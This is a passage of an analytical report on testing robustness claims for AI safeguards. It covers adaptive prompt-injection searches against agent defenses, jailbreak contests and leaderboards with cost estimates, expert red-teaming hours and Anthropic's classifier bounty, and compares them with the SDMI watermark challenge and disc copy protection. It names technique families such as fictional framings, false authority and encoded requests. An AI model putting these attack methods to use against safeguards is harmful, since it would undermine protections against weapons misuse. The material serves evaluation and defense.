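Reinforcement learning also succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers. With no defense, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 30% of scenarios under the fixed attack and in all of them under the search, so Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly helped against either attack.

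PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% with no defense to 39%. The results for MELON show why it is useful to test under Kerckhoffs's assumption that the attacker knows the design. When MELON protected the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defense and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

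Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack would fail by design in most of their scenarios. So "twelve out of twelve" describes defenses that try to recognize or resist hostile text, not those that keep such text away from the agent's decisions. Nasr and colleagues point out that the excluded systems suit fewer tasks.

### People against automated search

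The contest offered $20,000 in prizes. Contestants saw each model under a pseudonym and did not know whether it had a defense in place. Of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, at least one contestant succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%.

That comparison favors the people, because many of them attempted each scenario and the search had only one run. Three contestants tried all 29 scenarios, and the best succeeded in 75% of them, while the other two did worse than the search. A large group of people is a stronger attacker than one run of the search, but three individuals are too few to show that a typical skilled person is also stronger.

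A developer could truthfully publish a low attack success rate for a defense that people had broken. Contestants broke MELON when it protected Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode, but only 0.4% of their submissions worked.

The share of submissions that succeed also depends on how contestants behave. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 43.7% with Spotlighting. The higher rate probably does not mean that Spotlighting weakened the model. The contest rewarded the shortest working attacks, so anyone who had found one had a reason to submit trimmed versions, and each success raised the rate.

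### Why fixed lists of attacks understate risk

When Nasr and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-5 Mini, the AgentDojo template failed in every scenario, even without a defense. A developer who tested that model with the template could therefore have reported an attack success rate of zero with any defense or none. The search still succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defense and in 47% to 81% with one.

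The search never reached 90% against GPT-5 Mini, which also qualifies the paper's headline. Spotlighting seems to have helped that model, lowering the rate from 75% to 47%, although the researchers conclude that defenses of its type add no robustness. They expect a larger search budget would raise GPT-5 Mini's rate too.

Fixed lists of attacks become outdated because companies have had time to block what is on them. Developers often train a defense on known attacks and then test it on similar ones, so a good score may not carry over to new attacks. A real attacker also reads each refusal and tries something else, which a fixed list can't do. According to Nasr and colleagues, a defense supported mainly by a near-perfect score on a public benchmark often breaks more easily than most.

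Nathaniel Li and colleagues had found a similar gap in 2024, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Automated single-message attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against the defenses they studied, but people who could send several messages succeeded on more than 70% of a standard set of harmful requests.

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses language models as attackers. In each of 21 scenarios, the attacking model reads the target's responses and changes its approach for up to 15 rounds, while the target keeps no memory of earlier rounds. The attackers succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first attempt and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time within 15 rounds.

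Adaptation may explain only part of that increase. Even an attacker who learned nothing from failure would succeed at least once in about 14% of cases, given fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each, so the two sets of figures can't separate the effect of adapting from that of trying again. Other results are better evidence against fixed lists of attacks. The attacks bore little resemblance to those in existing benchmarks, and three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one found alone.

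The benchmark's averages also hid weaknesses. Attackers beat Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at similar overall rates, 8.3% and 11.1%. But in one scenario, they beat Opus in about nine of 15 runs (60%) and GPT-5.4 in about one of 15 (7%). A developer could therefore publish an accurate average for a model that usually fails at one task.

The difference in attack success rates between single messages and conversations varies widely among products. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a vendor's report on 15 commercial models, found that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with single messages and 24.7% with conversations. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 2.2% and 11.2%. Three Amazon Nova models resisted conversations better than single messages, so testers can't tell which rate is the worst case without measuring both.

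### Four commercial models under the same attacks

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 between late June and mid-July 2026. The researchers used the same broad set of attacks on all four models instead of tailoring attacks to each one. They started from 67 known jailbreak techniques, such as fictional framings, false claims of authority and encoded or translated requests, mostly taken from published papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted the techniques instead of copying them, because companies tend to block prompts that have circulated widely.

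Attackers usually combine techniques, and these 67 allow more than 100 million valid combinations. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer picked another 500. They tried the combinations on 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the goals state a harmful aim openly, and the rest are technical requests with little legitimate use.

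Testing every combination on every goal would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three rounds. They first tested each combination on eight goals in a domain and kept it if it worked on at least four. It then had to work on at least 12 of 24 new goals, and finally on at least 54 of all 72 (75%). A combination that passed the final round counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

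| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of each random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The red-teamer's judgment made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. But the expert mostly found more ways to exploit the same weaknesses, since the domains that random combinations broke most often were also the ones that expert combinations broke most often.

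Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models, and a run without any jailbreak suggests why. All four companies blocked at least 80% of plain biology requests before the model generated anything. Google blocked fewer than 3% of requests in every other domain. xAI blocked 39% of chemical requests and fewer than 9% in the remaining domains. OpenAI also blocked few chemical requests at this stage, but no chemical jailbreak worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, so other layers of defense must have stopped the attacks.

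Anthropic blocked every plain request in all five domains. Because all 360 goals are harmful, the ranking can't measure how many harmless questions a company also blocks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced another common test on 1 December, scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones of the same type.

Errors in scoring the responses add uncertainty. GPT-5.4 mini judged every response, and FAR.AI's own red-teamers labeled 600 of them as a check. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If those error rates applied evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of goals to score 75%.

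In biology, the judge missed a third of real successes. If those misses were spread evenly across jailbreaks, one that worked on every goal would score only about 67% and fail the test. They can't be spread quite that evenly, because the same procedure confirmed ten biology jailbreaks in the older Grok 4.3. But they still make the lack of biology jailbreaks in the newer models weaker evidence of robustness.

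Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors do not affect the ranking because they were similar across models. But they could compare how often the judge missed real jailbreaks only for Gemini and Grok, because the labeled responses from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models contained none. They also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct.

### Estimating the cost of a jailbreak

The $58 and $278 in the table are the money spent on testing each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For Grok 4.5, 63 jailbreaks at $58 each imply a total of about $3,700. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 may be minor variations on the same idea.

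Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who works through the combinations in random order and stops at the first success. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests and discards it if it works on fewer than half. A survivor goes through a longer test of 103 requests in all, enough to establish with reasonable confidence that it meets the 75% standard. The expected cost is:

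cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × D

Here c is the price of one attempt, N is the number of combinations, and s is the average chance that a combination passes the short test. W is the number expected to pass both tests. D corrects for near-duplicates and equals 1 when the successful combinations are all quite different.

In an invented example, each attempt costs one cent. Of 1,000 combinations, a tenth pass the short test and ten should pass both tests. Each combination takes 17.5 attempts on average, and the attacker tries 100 combinations to find one that works, so the search costs $17.50. If duplication doubles the search, the total is $35.

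Depending on the domain, this method gives $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology for both. The weakest domain can also depend on the method. For Grok 4.5, cyber was the cheapest domain by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive by this method, at $206.

When a search finds nothing, W is zero and the formula cannot be used. The researchers instead set W to about 3, because a search that should produce more than three successes has less than a 5% chance of producing none. This gives the figure of $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a lower limit for an attacker who picks at random from the same set of techniques. Testing twice as many combinations without success would roughly double that figure.

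FAR.AI's headline that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300 uses the simple average. On the second estimate, breaking Gemini costs more than $300 in every domain. The announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates the Grok 4.5 result by claiming that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked "across every domain we tested". According to the full report, a jailbreak counted toward the $58 average if it was universal in any one domain, and neither random search nor the red-teamer found a universal jailbreak for biology in Grok 4.5.

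### A minimum standard

FAR.AI built a Minimal Standard for Safeguards around the same attacks. To meet it, a developer must deploy reasonable, up-to-date defenses so that no known or easily discovered combination of attacks reliably produces usable help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. Failing the standard is more informative than passing it, because a failure shows that the model lacks protection other companies already use in their products, while a pass shows only that it resisted a sample of attacks from one set.

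That set leaves out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, because running them on so many combinations and goals would take too many resources. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. PIGuard and MELON both completely stopped the fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but an adaptive search then broke them.

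In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI also said the suite was deliberately not the hardest possible test. The researchers tested only chat, so the ranking gives no evidence about agents that use tools.

### Developers' claims and later tests

FAR.AI created the leaderboard partly because developers usually describe safeguards in their own terms, often by comparing a model with the previous version. Such a comparison can be accurate and still mislead. The red-teamer's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. That was a real improvement, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

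The results agree with Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of strong, layered safeguards, but they don't show how those safeguards would perform against attackers who adapt. Timm and colleagues credit both companies with more than a year of work on these defenses. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, a cybersecurity jailbreak led the US government to restrict Fable 5, and Anthropic made the model available again on 1 July. The newsletter describes the jailbreak as addressed, so FAR.AI's mid-July tests don't show how the model would have performed at its June launch.

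The ranking contradicts any general assurance from xAI or Google that their models resist misuse in all of these domains. It can't refute a specific refusal rate, because it measures the cost of a universal jailbreak, and a model can score very well on its developer's fixed set of prompts and still be cheap to jailbreak. Nasr and colleagues list xAI's model card for the earlier Grok 4 among the evaluations that rely on such sets.

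Another common test had the same models in first and last place. *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026), an index that the security vendor F5 published in August, ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last.

All four companies have released newer models since July or soon will, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers some of them. In November 2026, its attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the rates were 1.4% and 5.7%. These rates count individual breaks, which are much easier to find than universal jailbreaks, so they don't show that OpenAI's safeguards have become weaker since GPT-5.6 Sol.

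### Hours of expert work

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts need to find a jailbreak. Unlike FAR.AI's fixed combinations, these experts can adapt to what they see. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two models released six months apart and found that the newer one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. The institute also found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

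*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, reports that the time needed to jailbreak a model rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the improvements to engineering work on safeguards.

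The 40-fold figure applies only to two models and certain kinds of request, so it is not an industry average. UK Tech News' *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) nevertheless presented it as a general improvement in the time the institute needed to find a universal jailbreak.

Expert hours are hard to compare directly with FAR.AI's dollars, but seven hours of work costs less than $14,000 if the expert charges less than $2,000 an hour. The institute was testing older models, and Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol might take its experts much longer. Even so, a skilled person who adapts might pay less than a random search costs.

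## Copy-protection claims and the music industry's 2000 challenge

Robustness is hard to claim for copy protection because the customer who plays a song or film may also be the attacker. Unlike someone encrypting a letter, who only has to stop outsiders from reading it, a record company has to let every buyer's player turn the protected file into sound, and a hostile buyer can take the player apart. Chatbots have a similar problem with jailbreaks, since the attacker is usually an ordinary user.

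In 2000, the music industry invited the public to attack six copy-protection technologies it was considering. The industry and the attackers never agreed on how many had failed, and the dispute went to court.

### Hiding a signal in music

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) was a consortium of about 180 music, electronics and software companies. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents the major US record labels, announced it in December 1998 as listeners began trading MP3 files in large numbers. SDMI planned to hide a signal called a watermark in new recordings. Players that followed its standard would check for the watermark and block pirated copies.

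Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, led one of the teams that attacked the technologies. *Declaration of Edward Felten* (Felten, 2001), a statement for the later lawsuit, gives three requirements for a watermark: listeners must not notice it, a device must be able to detect it, and an attacker must be unable to remove it without unacceptably damaging the sound. The third requirement is a robustness claim that limits the attacker by audible damage, as ε limits changes to an image. But ε is a number, and people disagree about how much audible damage is too much.

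In a list of questions and answers, the team explained why it expected such schemes to fail. Horns (2000) forwarded the list to a cryptography mailing list in *Statement Regarding the SDMI Challenge*. Every player has to contain the detector, so attackers have many copies to study. They only have to destroy the watermark, whereas breaking a cipher usually requires recovering the hidden message. They can also try any change to the music that listeners would consider slight. The team thought watermarks could still be useful for other purposes.

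### The terms of the challenge

In an open letter published on 6 September 2000, SDMI wrote, "Attack the proposed technologies. Crack them." The challenge ran from 15 September to 8 October. It covered four watermarks (A, B, C and F) and two other technologies (D and E) that seemed intended to stop people from compiling their own CDs from separate tracks.

For each watermark, entrants received three two-minute clips: a song without the mark, the same song with it, and a different song with the mark. They had to produce a version of the second song that sounded the same but had no detectable mark. SDMI gave them no description of the technologies and no software for adding or detecting marks. To test an attempt, they had to send the file to an "oracle", an automated online system that accepted or rejected it. A rejection did not show whether the mark was still detectable or the sound quality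 had dropped.

SDMI offered $10,000 for each technology, to be shared among everyone who submitted a successful and distinct attack. To collect the money, winners had to sign a second agreement, which gave up the rights to their work and barred them from disclosing how the attack worked. Entrants who gave up the prize didn't have to sign it, and Felten's team did so because it wanted to publish.

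*Reading Between the Lines*, the paper on the challenge by Craver, McGregor and colleagues, points out that SDMI gave entrants less information than a real pirate would have. Anyone who bought a player could use it as a faster oracle, reverse-engineer its software and work for years. The test also excluded one likely attack. The watermarks seemed to combine a robust part, which survives compression, with a fragile part, which compression damages. A player could then reject a song that had the robust part but not the fragile one. A pirate could get around this by repairing the fragile part and leaving the robust one alone, but SDMI's oracle accepted only files with no detectable mark.

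These conditions made a successful attack more informative than a failed one. Someone who removed a mark without documentation could probably also remove it with a player at home. If nobody removed it in three weeks, SDMI would have learned little about what pirates could do in three years, which is one reason the cryptographer Bruce Schneier distrusts such contests.

### The boycott

Some of the people best able to attack the technologies refused to try. In *Boycott hacksdmi.org*, an open letter, *Linux Journal* technical editor Marti told SDMI that he would not do its "dirty work". He expected SDMI to announce afterwards that hackers had failed despite a $10,000 prize, and wrote that this would be wrong because they had declined to take part.

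The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, met SDMI representatives and then renewed its call for a boycott. EFF (2000) argued that the system would restrict fair use, the legal right to copy parts of a work for purposes such as criticism and teaching. It also objected that companies holding over 90% of the world's music were setting a single standard, leaving little room for competition.

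Some members of SDMI wanted the attackers to succeed. Janelle Brown interviewed half a dozen members from technology companies, all of whom asked for anonymity, for Salon's *Is the SDMI boycott backfiring?* (2000). They expected every watermark to break, and some hoped that this would force the record labels to start again. They worried that if good attackers stayed away, one or two watermarks would survive and SDMI would adopt them as proven. In a reply with the same title, Raymond (2000), a prominent supporter of the boycott, said the article had missed the boycott's tactical purpose, which was to teach record companies that securing music was futile.

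Stanton McCandlish of EFF gave Brown another reason to doubt a surviving technology. If all six broke, he said, SDMI could try a seventh and an eighth until attackers failed. The same problem can arise with only six candidates. Suppose, for illustration, that all six are weak and a short contest has an 80% chance of exposing each one independently. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%.

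By 27 September, people had downloaded the files more than 17,500 times and sent in about 150 possible breaks. The final total was 447 submissions, according to BetaNews' *SDMI Denies Hackers Trumped Security* (2000). Nobody knows how many skilled people the boycott kept away, and this uncertainty weakens any claim that a technology was secure because it survived the challenge, but not the evidence from successful attacks.

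### How the team found the marks

Felten's team had nine members from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. They began by comparing each marked song with its unmarked original.

| Watermark | What the comparison showed | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| A | Faint echoes whose timing changed 50 times a second | Reversed the marking process |
| B | Narrow gaps near 2,800 and 3,500 Hz | Filled the gaps with random values |
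| C | Short bursts of sound near 1,350 Hz | Shifted the pitch slightly, or filtered out that band |
| F | No analysis published | Varied the timing by up to 0.6 milliseconds |

The attack on A worked before the team understood the mark. At each frequency, let X be the unmarked song, Y the marked version and Z the second marked song. The ratio Y/X measures what marking did to the first song, so dividing by it should undo a similar change in the second:

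R = Z ÷ (Y/X)

For example, if marking had made one frequency 10% stronger in the first song, the attack divided that frequency's strength by 1.1 in the second. The researchers repeated this for each short section of the music, and the oracle accepted the result.

The researchers then studied technology A more closely. It added pairs of echoes, delayed by roughly multiples of a quarter of a millisecond, in a pattern that seemed to repeat every 16 sections, or about a third of a second. Once they knew what to look for, they searched patents and found a similar scheme in one from Aris, a company that had become part of Verance. The patent added little technical detail, but it confirmed that they were on the right track and probably identified the maker. SDMI had withheld documentation for a technology whose outline anyone could read in a patent, the kind of secrecy Kerckhoffs warned against.

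The attack on F needed even less knowledge. The team had developed the timing change to undo a distortion in A, then tried it on F, and it worked. *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (2025) reports a similar weakness in much newer systems, which mark computer-generated speech. It found that an attacker who knows nothing about the scheme can remove leading watermarks with very little loss of quality.

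The researchers also tested the oracle by sending it files with perfect sound and a detectable mark, and files with no mark but poor sound. It rejected both kinds. Felten concluded that any file the oracle accepted had passed both the watermark test and the sound-quality test, and the team listened to its own files as a further check. A second group independently reported defeating all four watermarks, in an announcement reposted by Webster (2001) on *JulienStern.org*.

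### The two other technologies

Craver and colleagues were more cautious about D and called their analysis of it incomplete. D added to each CD a very short, quiet track calculated from the disc's table of contents. SDMI supplied 100 correct pairs of tables and tracks, but its oracle returned "invalid" even for those. The team told SDMI about the fault during the challenge, but SDMI never fixed it.

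The researchers could still read the tracks. Each seemed to carry 16 bits repeated five times, which allows 65,536 codes. Among the 100 examples, they found two pairs with matching codes. If all 65,536 codes were equally likely, the chance of at least two matches would be only about 0.25%. With about 2,900 equally likely codes, the chance would be about 50%. This suggested that the calculation behind the codes was weaker than it looked, although SDMI might have chosen matching examples on purpose.

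SDMI provided an oracle for E but no music, and the team did not attempt an analysis. If E had gone unbroken, that would have shown mainly that entrants had no music to work with. The team later received hints that E had also been vulnerable.

### Whether the music still sounded good

SDMI counted an attack as successful only if it passed the oracle's test, worked on other songs, and produced sound that expert listeners, known as "golden ears", approved. The two sides therefore published very different results from the same contest.

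| Source and date | Result |
|---|---|
| Felten's team, October 2000 | All four watermarks defeated |
| Verance, 24 October | None of 153 attacks on its watermark succeeded |
| SDMI's director, 8 November | Three of six technologies survived, two failed and one was withdrawn |
| SDMI's awards | Two entrants broke the same one of five technologies |

The Verance figure comes from BetaNews' *Security Firm Claims Win Over Hackers In SDMI Challenge* (2000). In BetaNews' *SDMI Says At Least Three Technologies Survived Hacker Test* (2000), SDMI's director, Leonardo Chiariglione, added that one of the two successful attacks didn't work when the judges tried to reproduce it on other music. The two winners received $5,000 each, according to HITS Daily Double, a music trade publication.

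SDMI had good reason to ask whether an attack would work on other songs, since a pirate has little use for a method that works on only one clip. But its second round, unlike the first, gave entrants no oracle or unmarked originals. Felten refused to take part because the round offered researchers no information. He proposed repeating the attacks on new clips under the original conditions, but SDMI declined.

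The sound quality is harder to judge. Scott Craver, a graduate student on the team, told Salon (2000) that, by measurement, some of the attacks did no more damage than the watermarks themselves. In Stereophile's *Claims and Counterclaims in SDMI Hack Challenge*, he argued that a flaw might bother a recording engineer but not most people who download MP3s, the people SDMI had to stop. Linux Today, citing SDMI documents quoted in Salon, reported that an attack on Verance's watermark failed SDMI's listening test by only two votes to one.

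Both of the team's attacks on C passed the golden-ear test. For the other watermarks, Craver and colleagues concede that "some debate remains" about the sound quality. They were confident that more watermarked music would let them reduce the damage, but the terms of the challenge barred them from using the clips after it ended. The published evidence therefore supports their claim most strongly for C and does not rule out SDMI's doubts about A, B and F.

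### The letter of 9 April 2001

Felten's team planned to present its paper on 26 April 2001 at the Information Hiding Workshop, an academic conference in Pittsburgh. In late March, Felten sent Verance an advance copy at its request. On 9 April, Matthew Oppenheim, an RIAA lawyer and SDMI's secretary, urged Felten to withdraw the paper and have the conference copies destroyed.

Oppenheim (2001), in *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*, argued that publishing a way to remove Verance's watermark could lead directly to illegal copying, because the watermark was already in commercial use on DVD-Audio discs. He added that entrants had permission to attack only the sample files, and only during the challenge, so disclosure could bring legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law against bypassing copy protection and distributing tools that do so. He also offered to help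 find a way to share the academic parts of the research.

The dispute was partly about whether the challenge agreement allowed publication. The agreement required only prize winners to promise not to disclose their attacks, and Felten's team took this as permission for everyone else to publish. Oppenheim pointed to another clause, which reserved the companies' legal rights over anything the agreement did not "expressly authorize", and argued that the agreement did not expressly authorize publication.

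Verance then asked for 25 changes to the paper. Felten says the company never disputed the paper's accuracy, and that the changes would have removed nearly all the technical detail. The workshop's program chair dropped the paper because he feared a lawsuit, but his committee voted to restore it. The researchers then withdrew it. On 26 April, Felten (2001) told the workshop that they had decided not to expose themselves, their employers or the organizers to litigation.

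By then the threat could no longer keep the attacks secret, because someone had put an early draft on the internet six days before.

After the withdrawal, Oppenheim said in a statement, reprinted with *A Copy of the Letter Professor Felten Received from the RIAA* (2001), that SDMI had never intended to sue. He said SDMI felt an obligation to the companies that had volunteered their inventions for testing, and he described the dispute as one between "competing interests of scientists", those who invented the watermarks and those who broke them. The companies did have something to lose, but they had entered a test of whether their products could be broken, and they had no evident way to keep the answer from the public once the researchers declined the prize.

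### The lawsuit and publication

On 6 June 2001, EFF sued the RIAA, SDMI, Verance and the US attorney general on behalf of the researchers and USENIX, a computing association that had accepted the paper for its August security conference. The plaintiffs asked a federal court to declare publication lawful. Cary Sherman of the RIAA called the suit "inexplicable", since the RIAA had repeatedly said that it would not sue and did not object to publication. EFF (2001) replied that RIAA lawyers had spent nearly a month threatening people by telephone, and had changed their public position only after the talk was canceled.

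Verance's chairman also assured the judge on 25 June that the company would not sue over the papers named in the case (Leibowitz, 2001). Sherman later admitted to the Associated Press that the RIAA should have been more sensitive to how people would read its letter, according to Linux Today's *Salon/AP*.

Craver presented the paper at USENIX Security on 15 August. IT World Canada reported that Felten called the presentation a partial victory because the organizations would probably keep trying to suppress such work. In November, a federal judge dismissed the lawsuit without issuing the declaration the researchers wanted. EFF's *Felten, et al., v. RIAA, et al* records that the researchers decided not to appeal, citing assurances from the government and the industry that the threats would not be repeated.

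The threats never led to a lawsuit against the researchers, but Felten said in August that he had spent much more time defending his right to publish than on the original research. Even before the letter arrived, the team had left all computer code out of the paper's first version to reduce the legal risk. They put some back for USENIX after the threats came anyway.

The invitation to attack may also have protected the team. According to legal slides hosted by USENIX, a court was unlikely to treat the paper as a tool for bypassing copy protection. Taking a technology apart without permission might itself be illegal, according to the slides, but SDMI had given permission. Researchers who test a product without an invitation cannot make that argument, and testers of commercial AI models have asked for legal protection for similar reasons.

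### The HDCP findings that Ferguson withheld

Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer, studied High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) without an invitation. Intel developed HDCP to encrypt video on its way from a player to a screen. In *Censorship in action*, Ferguson (2001) wrote that he had found the system's documentation online and seen serious flaws. Someone with 50 HDCP displays, four computers and about two weeks could recover the master key, then use it to decrypt any protected film and build devices that the system would accept as genuine.

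Ferguson wrote a paper but decided not to publish it. In *Declaration of Niels Ferguson* (2001), he cited the threats against Felten and the recent arrest of Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer whose work on electronic books was apparently legal in Russia. An American lawyer had told Ferguson that even publishing in the Netherlands could expose him to prosecution, and he often traveled to the United States. He stressed that Intel had not threatened him, but he worried that prosecutors or a film studio might act against him.

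Because Ferguson withheld his paper, someone who looked only for published attacks in the summer of 2001 could have concluded that HDCP had survived scrutiny, even though an experienced cryptographer believed it was fatally flawed. Other experts couldn't check his result without the paper, so his account didn't prove a break. Ferguson also argued that silence would hurt the industry, which would build HDCP into many more devices before someone else found the flaw and published the key.

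### BD+ and the ten-year prediction

Film studios later tried to make copy protection easier to repair. BD+, a system for Blu-ray discs, let them change the protection on new discs after someone broke an earlier version. In July 2007, Richard Doherty, an outside analyst who did not speak for the system's developers, predicted that BD+ "won't likely be breached for 10 years". He added that a break would affect only one film and one player, as quoted in Slashdot's *Analyst Says Blu-ray DRM Safe For 10 Years*.

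Eight months later, on 19 March 2008, SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold disc-copying software, announced that it had broken BD+. TechNewsWorld reported that SlySoft had planned to release the software in December, so the announcement date may overstate how long the protection lasted. A test version had already copied some BD+ discs, although users reported problems with most of the titles then on sale.

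The March release worked on most titles, which contradicted Doherty's view that a break would be confined to one film. But Bender (2008) noted in *SlySoft cracks first generation BD+ encryption schemes* that the newest disc, *Hitman*, remained fully protected. The studios could still update BD+, but SlySoft soon broke a slightly changed second version, and broke a third about a month after its release, according to TechSpot. The ten-year prediction failed, but each update protected new discs for a short time.

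### Why updates help a server more than a disc

The value of an update depends on how quickly attackers respond. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) made this argument about AACS, a copy-protection system for high-definition discs. AACS relied on secret keys inside each player, and its operators could replace the keys after a leak. If attackers extracted new keys within about three weeks, as the post guessed, and the operators replaced them every twelve weeks, new discs would be protected for only the first three weeks of each cycle. Each extraction would also unlock every disc already on sale.

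Companies that run AI models on their own servers have a stronger position. A developer can add or change a safety classifier for all users at once, without replacing anything the users own. It can also monitor attempts and close accounts, whereas a film studio can't see what someone does with a disc at home. A new jailbreak doesn't reveal answers the model refused to give last month, though a patch can't take back harmful answers users have already received.

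A weekly update still gives little protection if attackers need only a few hours to find another jailbreak. Frequent updates also make a developer's claims harder for outsiders to check. A company that publishes a model's weights loses most of the advantage of updating, because users can keep running the old copy, just as they can keep an old disc.

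## Paid challenges to jailbreak a language model

AI companies that pay people to attack their models have to decide who may enter, what counts as a break, and who may publish the result, as SDMI did in 2000. Anthropic has released an unusually full record of one such effort, to test a defense called Constitutional Classifiers. Invited testers failed to find a universal jailbreak for a prototype. In February 2025 the company let the public attack a version of the system, and one team found a universal jailbreak within the week.

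### Training a classifier from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains how Anthropic trains the safety classifiers of that name, which are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers write a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers in every category. Software makes more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks. If a new danger appears, the researchers can change the rules and generate new training data.

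One classifier reads the user's input. A second scores the model's reply while the model is still writing it, so that the system can cut off a harmful answer partway. This output classifier therefore has to judge unfinished text. During training it sees every opening stretch of a reply and learns to predict whether the whole reply is harmful:

loss = λ · L(text) + sum over k = 1, …, T of BCE( y, p(harmful | first k tokens) )

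A token is a word or piece of a word, and T is the length of the reply. The label y is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. BCE (binary cross-entropy) grows as the predicted probability p moves away from y. Adding L(text), the usual error in predicting the next token, steadies the training, and λ sets its weight. The system stops the reply when p rises above a threshold.

### The invited bounty

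Anthropic ran its first test through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. Over two months, participants tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by classifiers, answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and described the system's design to them. Of those invited, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the model answered. Another language model scored the answers, and counted an answer if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model usually gave.

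None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Anthropic advertised "over 3,000 hours" of testing, which is a conservative figure. Sharma and colleagues estimated 4,720 hours from usage logs, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, but they warn that the testers' self-reported hours may have inflated the estimate.

One report seemed to succeed at first because a deployment error had let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply. Anthropic didn't count the report because the classifier itself had worked. That ruling is reasonable if the claim is about classifiers, but it would be a poor one for a claim about a product, since the user still received the text.

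The testers had also attacked a prototype that was unusable as a product, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. On the other hand, the partial successes may make the defense look weaker than it was. In the best reports, testers mostly rephrased a question until it sounded innocent, or asked for very long answers that earned points for their length. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the scoring had been easier to beat than the classifiers.

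### The automated test

Anthropic then built a cheaper version that refused far fewer requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's public announcement, describes a test of this version on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

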